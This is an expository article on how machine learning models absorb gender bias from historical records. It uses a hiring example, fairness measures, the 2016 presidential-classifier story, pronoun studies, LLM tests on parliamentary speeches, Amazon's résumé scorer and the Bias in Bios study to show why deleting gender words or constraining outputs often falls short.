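# Gender bias learned from historical data, and its removal by rules and constraints on model outputs

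## How a model learns a gender pattern from past records

Gender bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a model treats women and men that the task does not justify. A machine learning model derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. When the task concerns people, the examples are mostly records of past decisions by employers, banks, universities and voters. Law and custom long kept women out of many positions, and a model fitted to these records learns that pattern. A common example is a system that must judge a woman candidate for president after being trained only on examples of male presidents. The same problem occurs with résumés, job adverts, translations and pictures.

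In an early legal analysis, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) warned that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of the people whose decisions it learns from, and that a seemingly useful pattern in the data may be a pattern of past exclusion. Engineers have since tried to remove such patterns by deleting words, reweighting data, constraining outputs, instructing the model and editing its internals. Each method depends on an assumption, often unstated, about how the pattern got into the data.

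### From past examples to a score

Most models that help make decisions about people are built with supervised learning, in which a model learns patterns from past examples, called training data. Each example pairs features, such as what an employer could see about an applicant, with a label, the outcome somebody recorded, such as "hired" or "not hired". A training algorithm then searches for the rule that predicts labels from features with the fewest or smallest errors. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls the next step a "leap of faith", because the user has to assume that new people will follow the pattern in the past examples.

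A hypothetical employer has 100 past applicants, 80 men and 20 women, who all took a work test. In this example, unlike in real hiring, the test is perfect, so the applicants who passed are exactly those who are suitable for the job.

| | Applicants | Passed the test (suitable) | Hired | Hired, out of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

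Half the men and half the women were suitable, but the hiring committee hired four in five of the suitable men and two in five of the suitable women. It hired nobody who failed the test.

The simplest model of this table is a lookup that scores each applicant by the share of past applicants with the same combination of features who were "hired". The textbook's chapter *Classification* describes the ideal score this way. Real algorithms only approximate it, because with many features most combinations appear rarely or never. In this table, a man who passed scores 32/40, or 0.8, a woman who passed scores 4/10, or 0.4, and everyone who failed scores 0.

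The employer turns scores into decisions by setting a cut-off. If wrongly selecting and wrongly rejecting an applicant are equally bad, the best cut-off is 0.5, which produces the fewest errors. With that cut-off, the model selects all 40 suitable men and no women, even though the committee had favoured men only by a margin.

The rule "select men who passed" agrees with 88 of the committee's 100 decisions, while the rule "select everyone who passed" agrees with 86. An algorithm designed only to maximize agreement with those decisions is therefore working correctly when it chooses the discriminatory rule.

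Deleting the gender column works in this table because the only remaining feature, the test result, carries no information about gender. Everyone who passed scores 36/50, or 0.72, and the model selects all 50 of them. Real files contain many proxies, which are features that statistically reveal gender. If all 20 women had attended women's colleges, a "college" column would restore the old scores exactly. Proxies can also be much less obvious. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One such signal is nearly useless for guessing a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they identify it with high accuracy.

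Deleting every proxy is not a good solution either, because some proxies are relevant to the job. The textbook's *Introduction* mentions the age at which a person began to program, which correlates with gender but also bears on how well the person programs.

### Exclusion, biased labels and scarcity

A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in the data. In the table, the base rate of being hired is 40% for men and 20% for women. Different histories could have produced that gap, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another.

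In the first case, the employer barred women from the job until recently, so the low figure for women is accurate. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias and point out that it can exist even with perfect measurement and sampling. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, so a page of results with 5% women would have been accurate. More data cannot settle whether the results should match that figure, and Google changed them to show more women. In hiring, exclusion also leaves the records with no evidence of how the excluded women would have performed. The remedy has to come from outside the records, either from a decision about what the output should be or from new evidence about women who now get the job.

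*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes explicit that a gender gap in the data counts as historical bias only if we assume that the trait in question should not, in principle, depend on gender. Someone who takes the data at face value will read the same gap as a legitimate difference between the groups, and the hiring record alone is not enough to determine which reading is right.

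Now suppose women could always apply, but the committee marked them down. The fault lies in the label, which records the committee's opinion rather than the applicant's suitability. This happened at St George's Hospital, whose medical school used a program to imitate its admissions staff. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the program matched the staff's evaluations with 90 to 95% fidelity. It discriminated because it accurately reproduced the staff's past decisions, which had been racist and sexist.

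Such a model needs a better label, but good ones are hard to find. Performance reviews carry the prejudices of the managers who write them. Sales figures look more objective, but customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others for reasons unrelated to skill, as the *Introduction* notes. Finding a better label is probably still worth the effort. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than removing some of the group's examples. Those experiments were not limited to hiring, so the size of the effect in hiring remains uncertain.

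Having few records for women causes a separate problem. Only ten women in the table passed the test, so one extra hire among them would raise their score from 0.4 to 0.5, while one extra hire among the men would raise theirs only from 0.8 to 0.825. The model's estimate for women is therefore less reliable. In more detailed data, an algorithm may also apply to women a pattern that holds only for men.

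The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI* describes the best-known case, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM, which made two of the programs, then improved them, mostly by broadening the training data.

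More data fixed that problem, but it does not fix every kind of bias. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story of two colleagues. One has a smile detector that often misses women's smiles; she collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. The other has a model that rates job candidates and was trained on scores people assigned. He collects many more women's records, but nothing changes. The same would happen with the invented table. With 200 women instead of 20, the same committee would have passed over 60 of the 100 suitable ones, and the model would still score a suitable woman at 0.4, but with more statistical confidence. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) also states that more data can offset a skewed sample, but not faulty measurement or an unjust history.

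A real employer may well have all of these problems at once. Analysts can seldom tell from the data how much of a gap comes from prejudiced managers, how much from an unwelcoming workplace and how much from schooling years earlier.

### Description, forecast and recommendation

The committee hired 40% of the suitable women. It is reasonable to forecast that it will hire a suitable woman with probability 0.4, as long as the committee and the applicants stay much the same. Neither the past record nor the forecast supports a recommendation to prefer men. The score predicts what the committee would do, but the employer presumably wants to know who would do the job well, and all ten women who passed the test would.

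The *Introduction* gives a medical example of a true pattern that is a bad basis for decisions. An early system learned from hospital records that patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia. This was true, probably because they were more likely to receive in-patient care. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have turned away patients whom admission had been protecting.

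Acting on a score also changes the next set of records. If the hypothetical employer hires by its model for a year and then retrains it, the new data will include suitable women, none of whom were hired. These records will match the model's forecast because the employer acted on it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) accordingly separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This separation also matters for the meaning of "bias". *When AIs must overcome the data* (Varoquaux, 2024) defines bias as the gap between the available data and the behaviour one wants, so no dataset is unbiased for every purpose. The invented table, for example, is excellent data for a historian of the committee but poor data for choosing staff.

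### Measures of fairness

To judge whether decisions are fair to women and men, researchers compare rates. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that a system selects. The committee selected 32 of 80 male applicants, a rate of 40%, and 4 of 20 female applicants, a rate of 20%.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, is the requirement that these two figures match:

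P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

The committee fails it, and the model with a cut-off of 0.5 fails it more badly, at 50% for men and 0% for women. The four-fifths ratio is a looser version, which divides the lower selection rate by the higher and treats a result under 0.8 as a warning sign; the committee's ratio is 0.5. (The ratio comes from US guidelines that, in the view of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law.)

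Equal opportunity looks only at people who are in fact suitable, and requires that men and women among them have the same chance:

P(selected | suitable, woman) = P(selected | suitable, man)

The committee selected 80% of suitable men and 40% of suitable women. The model's figures are 100% and 0%.

A committee can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. Suppose the committee, under pressure to improve its numbers, hires four more women without looking at their test results, and all four had failed. It has now hired 8 of 20 women, or 40%, the same rate as for men. Suitable women are still half as likely to be hired as suitable men, and the four new recruits will struggle in the job and give later managers a reason to distrust women applicants. *Classification* objects to equal selection rates because an employer can achieve them while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly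 in the other.

Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. A score is calibrated if 70% means a 70% chance of the outcome, for women and men alike:

P(outcome | score = r, woman) = P(outcome | score = r, man) = r

Ordinary training tends to produce roughly calibrated scores without special effort, but a score calibrated to past hiring does not necessarily measure suitability. The invented model is perfectly calibrated for the outcome "hired", since 40% of the women it scores at 0.4 got the job, yet all the women with that score were suitable.

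Equal opportunity has the same weak point. Real employers have no record of true suitability, and if an auditor uses "hired" in its place, the committee automatically passes, because every man and woman counted as suitable was hired. Equal selection rates doesn't require a record of suitability, which is one of its advantages. When base rates differ between the groups, employers generally can't satisfy all the measures at once.

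### Where a fix can go

Engineers can intervene at five points. *FairRF* (2026), a study of methods for making software fairer, lists the three traditional ones as before, during and after training.

Before training, developers can change the data by adding examples, correcting labels, dropping features, or reweighting. Reweighting counts some examples more than others so that gender and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data.

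During training, developers can change the algorithm's objective, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal selection rates to the count of errors it minimizes. According to *Classification*, this can preserve the most usefulness for a given degree of equality, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process, which a company that buys its software often lacks.

Developers can adjust a model's outputs after training. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to an employer with 25 places. The model ranks 40 men above every woman, so men get all 25. An output constraint is an explicit rule that the outputs must satisfy, whatever the model has learned. It could require equal selection rates, in which case 20 men and 5 women would get places, a quarter of each group. This method works on any model, even one whose workings are secret. The usual objection is that it openly treats people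 differently by gender.

Researchers have also tried to reduce bias in large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and respond to written requests. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists careful wording of the request among the available methods. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), the instruction on gender begins "Please respond without gender stereotypes or bias" and then gives examples of neutral behaviour. In the same study, the researchers also change the numbers that pass through the model's last five layers as it runs, subtracting the component that they associate with the bias.

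*FairRF* notes that gains in fairness generally come with some loss of accuracy. In the invented table, whether accuracy falls depends on what it is measured against. Selecting everyone who passed, regardless of gender, lowers agreement with the committee from 88 decisions to 86, but raises the number of decisions that are correct about who could do the job from 90 to 100.

Interventions to reduce bias are often unreliable in practice. *FairSelect* (2026) compared methods applied at several stages. Only a minority of runs that used a single method improved the fairness measures, and many had no effect or widened the gaps between subgroups. Combinations of methods succeeded more often, but the result of any intervention depended heavily on the model, the dataset and the source of the bias.

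## The presidential-candidate example

The familiar story of a system trained only on male presidents probably comes from a real test, but the system in that test was trained on much more. Before the 2016 US election, Ed Tyantov, a developer of the Russian app Artisto, ran photographs of five politicians through an image classifier, a model that returns the categories that best fit a picture. EWDN's *Russian neural networks predict Donald Trump will be next US president* lists the five categories returned for each photograph. Most of the categories are strings of near-synonyms, which the table shortens.

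| Photograph | Categories returned |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | ex-president; president; secretary general; President of the United States; minister |
| Hillary Clinton | Secretary of State; Donna; first lady; auditor; girl |
| Barack Obama | head of the company; minister; President of the United States; executive vice president; business magnate |
| Vladimir Putin | centrist; president; President of the United States; chief executive officer; former president |
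| Angela Merkel | secretary of state; minister; executive vice president; skeptic; chief executive officer |

All three men received "President of the United States", although only Obama held that office, and neither woman received it. This may be gender bias, but the test can't show that it is.

### What the classifier had learned

According to EWDN, Mu Li, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, built the model from 14 million images in 21,000 categories, and the right category was among its top five answers 70% of the time. *Training Deep Net on 14 Million Images by Using A Single Machine*, from the makers of MXNet, a free software library for neural networks, describes a general-purpose model with matching figures: 14,197,087 images, 21,841 categories and 69.6%. Tyantov very likely used that model. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that researchers found through web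 searches to illustrate English nouns, from trees to professions. EWDN adds that the network had "seen" over a thousand photographs of various heads of state, a small part of the 14 million.

MXNet's developers warn against using the raw output over so many categories. When they tried a photograph from Mount Rainier that shows a mountain, a valley, trees and a bridge, the top five categories were fir, spruce, Amabilis fir, Douglas fir and mountain hemlock. These closely related categories left no room on the list for anything else in the photograph. Similarly, three of the five entries on Trump's list are kinds of president. Clinton's list doesn't show whether "president" came sixth or six-thousandth for her.

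Many of ImageNet's categories also describe things that a picture can't show. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed its 2,832 categories of people and judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive. Of the remaining 1,239, they found only 158 that a picture can properly show. "Philanthropist" is their example of one that it can't, and being president seems no easier to see. A classifier can learn such a category only from what tends to appear with it in photographs, such as a dark suit, a flag or a man's face.

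Clinton's top category was correct, because she had been Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013. The classifier may have learned the category partly from pictures of her. Merkel got the same category but never held the office, which suggests that the classifier had learned a more general pattern. Three of the four people who served as Secretary of State between 1997 and early 2013 were women, so the common feature of the pictures in that category may have been a woman in a formal jacket. If so, the classifier did use gender, and it learned the association from women who had held the job.

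Five photographs can't isolate the effect of gender, because the politicians also differ in identity, age, clothing and background, and EWDN reports that the network uses facial features, clothes, accessories and background. To isolate it, Tyantov would have needed pictures that differed only in gender, or pictures of several hundred unknown men and women in similar settings, and he would have had to compare the score for one fixed category across all of them.

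### The retelling

EWDN's headline had already presented a resemblance as a forecast. A few days before the election, *Algorithmic determinism and the limits of artificial intelligence* (Polonski, 2016) also gave a different account of the training data. It doesn't name Tyantov but almost certainly refers to his test, and it says the networks had learned from images of past US presidents, all of them male. Polonski, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, concluded that because the data contained no women presidents, the system could not work out that gender was irrelevant, and that "it would vote for Trump".

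The real classifier had categories such as "first lady" and "girl", so its training data included women. It had no information about voters, so it wasn't predicting an election. Trump's victory made the story more memorable, but a random guess between the two candidates would have been right half the time.

Polonski is right in general that a model can't learn from its records what they don't contain, but the idealised version of the example behaves differently from the story.

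### A file with no women presidents

Suppose a file contains only the 45 men who have been president of the United States, each labeled "president". It has no unsuccessful candidates, and gender never varies in it. The rule "everyone is a president" makes no errors on this file, so an algorithm that minimizes errors will accept any candidate, woman or man.

Such a file can be used to measure how closely a candidate resembles past presidents, and a woman would score lower than an otherwise identical man. Anything else new about a candidate would lower the score too. In 2016 Trump had neither held public office nor served in the military, while every earlier president had done at least one. Clinton had been a senator and Secretary of State, as had several presidents. Which of them scored higher would depend on the features used, since Clinton might well have scored higher on careers and Trump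 might have scored higher on photographs.

To learn what separates winners from losers, the file needs losers. Adding the defeated nominees of the major parties brings in two women, Clinton in 2016 and Kamala Harris in 2024. (Somebody has to choose this comparison group. Adding every adult citizen instead would bring in over a hundred million women, nearly all of whom never ran.) Both women have the negative label, and this causes a technical problem for logistic regression, one of the most common methods for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. With gender as the only feature, the method estimates

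P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bw))

where w is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The number a sets the chance for men, and b shifts it for women. Training looks for the values that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

Let p be the probability of winning that the model assigns to a woman nominee. The probability that two women both lose is (1 − p)². With p at 25% this is 0.56, with p at 1% it is 0.98, and with p at 0.01% it is 0.9998. The fit keeps improving as p shrinks, and p reaches zero only when b is minus infinity, so b has no finite best estimate. In practice the software stops at a very large negative value of b, perhaps with a warning.

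Engineers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. A standard form subtracts (λ/2)b² from the logarithm of the probability that training maximizes, and the engineer picks the strength λ. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the chance for men at one half, so that a = 0. (When two men run against each other, one of them wins.) The best b then satisfies 2p = −λb, which gives these answers:

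| Penalty strength λ | Estimated chance for a woman nominee |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

Every row uses the same records, so the choice of λ determines whether a woman nominee looks nearly equal or nearly hopeless. An engineer who accepts the software's default λ makes that choice, even without ever having thought about women in politics. Engineers usually choose λ by testing which value best predicts records held back from training. That doesn't help with the gender coefficient, because the only two women in the records both lost, so holding them back would always favour the weakest penalty. Reweighting the records also fails, because no choice of weights can add a woman president to a file that has none.

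If one of the two women had won, the unpenalised estimate would be finite, at one half, but still very uncertain.

### One in 47 or one in four

A simpler method for small counts is Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, it estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), as though there had been one extra success and one extra failure. The rule follows from treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any data. It suits this problem because its estimate is never exactly zero.

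Applied to the presidents, Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/47, or about 2%, because none of the 45 trials produced a woman president. Applied to the women nominees, it gives 1/4, or 25%, because there were two trials and no successes. Both calculations are correct, though their results differ by a factor of nearly twelve.

The 1/47 is an estimate of how often a president is a woman, for someone who knows nothing about who is running, so it is of no use once a party has nominated a woman. It assumes that one unchanging process produced all 45 presidents and will produce the next, which is a poor description of US history. The constitutional amendment that gave women the vote dates from 1920, and no major party nominated a woman for president before 2016, so most of the 45 were certain to be men before anyone voted.

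The 1/4 is an estimate of how often a woman wins once a major party has nominated her, which is closer to what people wanted to know in 2016 and 2024. But it is based on only two elections. After two losses, the probability that the true rate lies above some value x is (1 − x)³. Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a 95% interval from about 1% to 71%, so the data is compatible with either a severe handicap or an advantage for women. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the two elections as independent when both women lost to the same man.

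Neither estimate bears on how well a woman would govern. Who wins depends on voters, and partly on their prejudices. *Gender dynamics on Twitter during the 2020 U.S. Democratic presidential primary* cites survey research by Valentino and colleagues on the 2016 election, which found that hostile sexism correlated strongly with support for Trump, second only to party identification. A forecaster may legitimately take that into account, but hardly needs to with good polls, because people's answers to "Clinton or Trump?" already reflect their views of women candidates.

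Predicting who would govern well requires a different label, based on performance in office. For women, that evidence has to come from outside the dataset, for instance from women who have governed US states or led other countries. Without such evidence, assuming that gender is irrelevant to competence is a more defensible starting point than assuming that every woman excluded in the past was excluded for lack of merit.

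A party that refuses to nominate women because they seem less likely to win confuses the two questions and preserves the pattern in the historical data.

### Three rules applied to the example

The obvious remedy is to delete the gender column. This removes the runaway coefficient and guarantees that a woman and a man with otherwise identical records get the same score. In the file of nominees, where gender was the only feature, everyone now gets the overall rate of about one half. A fuller file would still contain proxies for gender, such as having been First Lady, which no man has been. Amazon had the same problem with proxies when it removed gendered words from its résumé scorer. The long exclusion of women also affects columns that look neutral, such as military command or years as a governor. The rule can't be applied to photographs, because they have no gender column.

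Deleting gender makes an election forecast less accurate if voters treat women differently, because the model loses a feature that predicts the result. A judgement of competence loses no accuracy this way unless someone can show that gender predicts competence.

An engineer could instead require equal average scores for women and men. If men average 50% and women 34%, as they did with λ = 1, adding 16 points to each woman's score closes the gap. The arbitrary choice of λ then no longer affects the comparison between the groups. But the order among the women stays the same, so if resemblance to past presidents raises a candidate's score, the woman who resembles them most will still have an advantage over the others. The averages may also differ for a good reason. If women have to overcome prejudice to win a nomination, those who succeed may be stronger than the typical male nominee, and equal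 averages would then underrate them. Requiring equal averages is therefore an assumption about the groups that needs justification from outside the file.

The third rule is an output constraint that requires equal numbers of women and men among the nominees and leaves the scores unchanged. Since each party nominates one person at a time, the numbers can only balance over several elections. The rule gives women equal access to nominations and, unlike the other two, would create records that don't yet exist, though slowly. Two parties make 20 nominations over ten elections, so ten women would run in about 40 years. If five of them won, the 95% interval for a woman nominee's chance of winning would still run from 23% to 77%. A party could also obey the rule cynically by nominating women in years when it expects to lose, which would make the new records worse than having none.

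I would not impose any of the three on the scores of a model that predicts who will win, though the last may be a sensible rule for a party.

 

### Pronouns for the next president

People also have trouble with the absence of women from the record of US presidents, even when they expect a woman to win. In *Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events*, von der Malsburg, Poppels and Levy (2020) tested 24,863 US citizens in 12 rounds around the 2016 election, from June 2016 to January 2017. Each person did one of three tasks. Some used sliders to estimate each candidate's chance of winning. Others completed a text that began with the next president's swearing-in and broke off where a pronoun would come naturally. The rest read a passage about the next president one word at a time, pressing a key for each word while software timed them.

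This design separates what people expect from the pronouns they use. If pronouns depended only on expectations, people would use "she" when a woman has a 55% chance of winning as often as they use "he" when a man has the same chance.

Few people used "she" for the next president, even when they thought a woman would probably win. Participants on average put the chance of a woman winning above 50% for most of the campaign and at just over 60% before the vote, according to Trafton (2020), in *'She' goes missing from presidential language*, an MIT news release on the study. These estimates may have understated their confidence in Clinton, because they still gave Bernie Sanders about a 5% chance after he had left the race. Among people who used a pronoun, over 25% at first wrote "he", fewer than 10% wrote "she" and around half wrote "they". As Clinton's victory came to seem more likely, the share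 using "they" rose to about 60%, but the share using "she" did not rise. Readers who saw "she" took about a third of a second longer than readers who saw "he", a large delay in research of this kind.

The pattern was different in Britain in 2017, when Theresa May was already prime minister and the clear favourite. Trafton reports that before the election about 25% of participants used "she" and fewer than 5% used "he". Yet people read "she" no faster than "he", so some of the disadvantage remained.

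In *Bias against "she" pronouns can be rapidly overcome by changing event expectations*, Poppels, Boyce and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,611 people and the 2020 vice-presidential race between Harris and Mike Pence. Before the vote, "she" was much rarer than "he", although people expected Harris to win. Within days of the result, "she" was slightly more common, and people read it faster. This shift is weaker evidence of a changed stereotype than it may seem, because by then everyone knew which person the sentence was about.

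Data from the 2024 election support that caution. In *Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events*, Vigly, Boyce and colleagues (2025) tested 2,552 people when Harris, by then vice-president, was running against Trump. Participants rated the two about equally likely to win. Before the vote, 64% of the pronouns were "they", 22% "he" and 14% "she", and "she" again took longest to read.

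These results show an additional source of skew in machine learning, which better records of office-holders would not remove because language models learn from what people write. In the summer of 2016, text about the next president would have contained few instances of "she", even from writers who expected Clinton to win. The words used about politicians also differ by gender. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* found that the words most typical of comments about women more often concerned body, clothing or family, while those most typical of comments about men more often concerned their profession.

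### Language models and politicians

*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), an early study of how models reproduce such associations, covered 250,000 politicians, six models and seven languages. The researchers gave each model a politician's name next to a blank and collected the adjectives and verbs it filled in. The words were more negative for men in English but for women in most of the other languages, so a gender gap measured in English is a poor guide to the same model's gap in Hindi or Russian. Larger models were not significantly more biased than smaller ones.

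More recent tests use real political speech. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, collected about 22,000 speeches from European Parliament debates and linked them to the speakers' recorded votes. They asked five language models to guess from a speech alone whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, labelled 71% of the women as men and 18% of the men as women.

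Llama's overall accuracy was 60%. Since 59% of the test examples came from men, answering "male" every time would have done almost as well. GPT-4o's errors were spread much more evenly between the sexes, but its accuracy was only 61%. Formal speeches apparently contain few reliable signs of gender, and the models differed mainly in their default answers when those signs were missing. Llama's default was male, much as "he" was the default pronoun for a president.

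In *ParlAI Vote*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined the explanations GPT-4o gave in 792 cases where it was confident and wrong. The word "assertive" appeared as a sign of a man in 515 of them, and "emotional" as a sign of a woman in 183. Where the explanation mentioned economic topics, the model had guessed "male" 145 times and "female" 31 times; for human rights, the figures were 3 and 65. A model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that the stereotypes had some influence on its guesses.

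Yang and colleagues also ran a test that comes much closer to isolating gender than Tyantov's did. They asked the models to predict each member's vote from the topic, the speech, and a line labeling the member male or female. They could then label every speaker male, or every speaker female, and leave the rest of the request unchanged, so any difference in accuracy must come from the label, apart from random variation.

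| Model | Accuracy, all labelled male | Accuracy, all labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude-3.5 | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 83.7% |

The word "female" made predictions worse in four of the five models, by seven percentage points in the worst case and by less than one in Gemini. All five models have since been superseded, and their results vary too much to apply to current models. The test also measures how well a model predicts a politician's vote, which is a different task from judging whether she deserves her seat.

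Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in guessing gender by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral, which means training them further on examples of the task. They used 5,000 speeches, split fairly evenly between men and women. The F1 score for women, which combines the share of women a model identifies with the share of its "female" answers that are right, fell from 37 to 20 for Llama and from 45 to 32 for Mistral. Each model's overall accuracy changed by less than two points. Unlike the file of presidents, this training data had thousands of examples from women, yet the models became more inclined to answer "male".

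## Amazon's résumé scorer and the removal of gendered words

Amazon started building software to score job applicants' résumés in 2014 and abandoned the project by early 2017. Dastin (2018) first reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Almost everything the public knows about the tool comes from these sources.

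### What the tool did

The tool gave candidates between one and five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for it, each for a particular job function and location. Each model recognised some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models were trained on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The models gave little weight to common skills such as programming languages. According to one source, they favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

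Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Executives lost hope in the project and disbanded the team, but bias was only one of the reasons. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random. Even a gender-neutral version would have been useless with that fault, so the end of the project does not prove that the bias was impossible to fix.

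Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems but said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at them. It is not known whether any woman was turned down for a job because of the tool. Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles. A leaked memo, covered in ERE's *Why is Amazon encouraging recruiters to resign* (2022), described a newer program called Automated Applicant Evaluation.

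Dastin does not specify which outcome the models learned to predict. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) treats it as past hiring, in which case the penalty on "women's" may reflect earlier recruiters' decisions. If the models instead rewarded resemblance to earlier applicants, the word would have lowered a score because few earlier résumés contained it.

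Having few computer science graduates may have made the colleges' penalty worse. The Spoke's *Is AI Sexist?* reports that Wellesley, a women's college in Massachusetts, had 6 computer science graduates in 2008 and 55 in 2018. Nobody has confirmed that Wellesley was one of the two colleges, but with so few graduates, a handful of rejections could have produced a large penalty.

### Why the information survives

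An algorithm trained on biased hiring decisions uses any proxy for gender that helps predict them. While the word "women's" is in the data, it accounts for part of the gap between men and women in the labels, so weaker proxies add less. If engineers delete the word and retrain the model, the labels still contain the gap, and the algorithm fits it by giving more weight to the remaining proxies, such as a college, a sport or a verb.

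Engineers could instead set the weight of "women's" to zero in the finished model. This would remove one penalty from a woman's résumé but leave the others, because the other weights would not change. Dastin does not report which kind of edit Amazon made.

Two weak proxies can together reveal gender completely. In a country that drafts men, but not women, into the army for a year after school, an employer might delete names, gender and military service from 60 applications but keep two dates.

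| Left school | Began university | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2010 | 10 | 0 |
| 2010 | 2011 | 0 | 15 |
| 2011 | 2011 | 10 | 0 |
| 2011 | 2012 | 0 | 15 |
| 2012 | 2012 | 10 | 0 |

Using only the school date, a person can correctly guess the gender of at most 40 of the 60 applicants, or 67%, by guessing "man" for 2010 and 2011 and "woman" for 2012. The university date alone also gives 40 correct guesses, while tossing a coin would give about 30. The two dates together reveal every applicant's gender, because the difference between them is one year for every man and zero for every woman. A model that adds up weighted features can calculate this difference by giving one date a positive weight and the other an equal negative weight.

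In a real country, some men would avoid the draft and some women would take a year off, so the match would be imperfect. But an employer who checked the columns one at a time would underestimate the problem.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues measured how clues to gender add up in résumés. They produced 4,000 versions of 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, guessed each candidate's gender. With only the languages visible, its F1 score, averaged over men and women, was 0.474, about the same as random guessing. Adding activities raised the score to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. The researchers chose stereotypical items, such as baking pastries for women and building custom PCs for men, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

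### Online biographies without gender words

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested the removal of gendered words on 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They cut each biography's first sentence, which names the occupation, and trained three types of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. These ranged from one that uses only which words occur to a neural network that processes the words in order. Each type was trained once with first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" left in, and once with them removed.

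The classifiers treated women and men differently even though the labels came from the biographies themselves and not from a prejudiced committee. With the gender words present, the simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, so it failed the test of equal opportunity. Because few surgeons are women, signs that a person is a woman count as evidence against "surgeon". Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would get a pool with a smaller share of women than the data contained. Swapping the gender words for those of the other sex changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of all predictions, depending on the classifier.

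Deleting the words shrank the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But some occupations kept large gaps, and the classifiers still tended to do worst at recognising women in the occupations with the fewest women. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and how much better it recognised women than men fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

To see how much information about gender was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict it from the cleaned text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The simplest classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother". Those words could have been deleted too, but too many words correlated with gender to delete them all. The neural network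 that predicted occupation also gave "women" more weight when trained on the cleaned text than when trained on the full text, as one would expect after a deletion.

Deleting a word from the training data doesn't ensure that a model will ignore it later. When processing biographies that contained "she", the network trained on cleaned text gave the word more weight than the network trained on the original text. The researchers attribute this to the network's numerical representations of words, which came from other text and already linked "she" to related words.

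Some of the remaining gap may have a different cause. Women and men in the same occupation may have different specialties, some of which may be harder for a classifier to recognise.

### Deleting thousands of words

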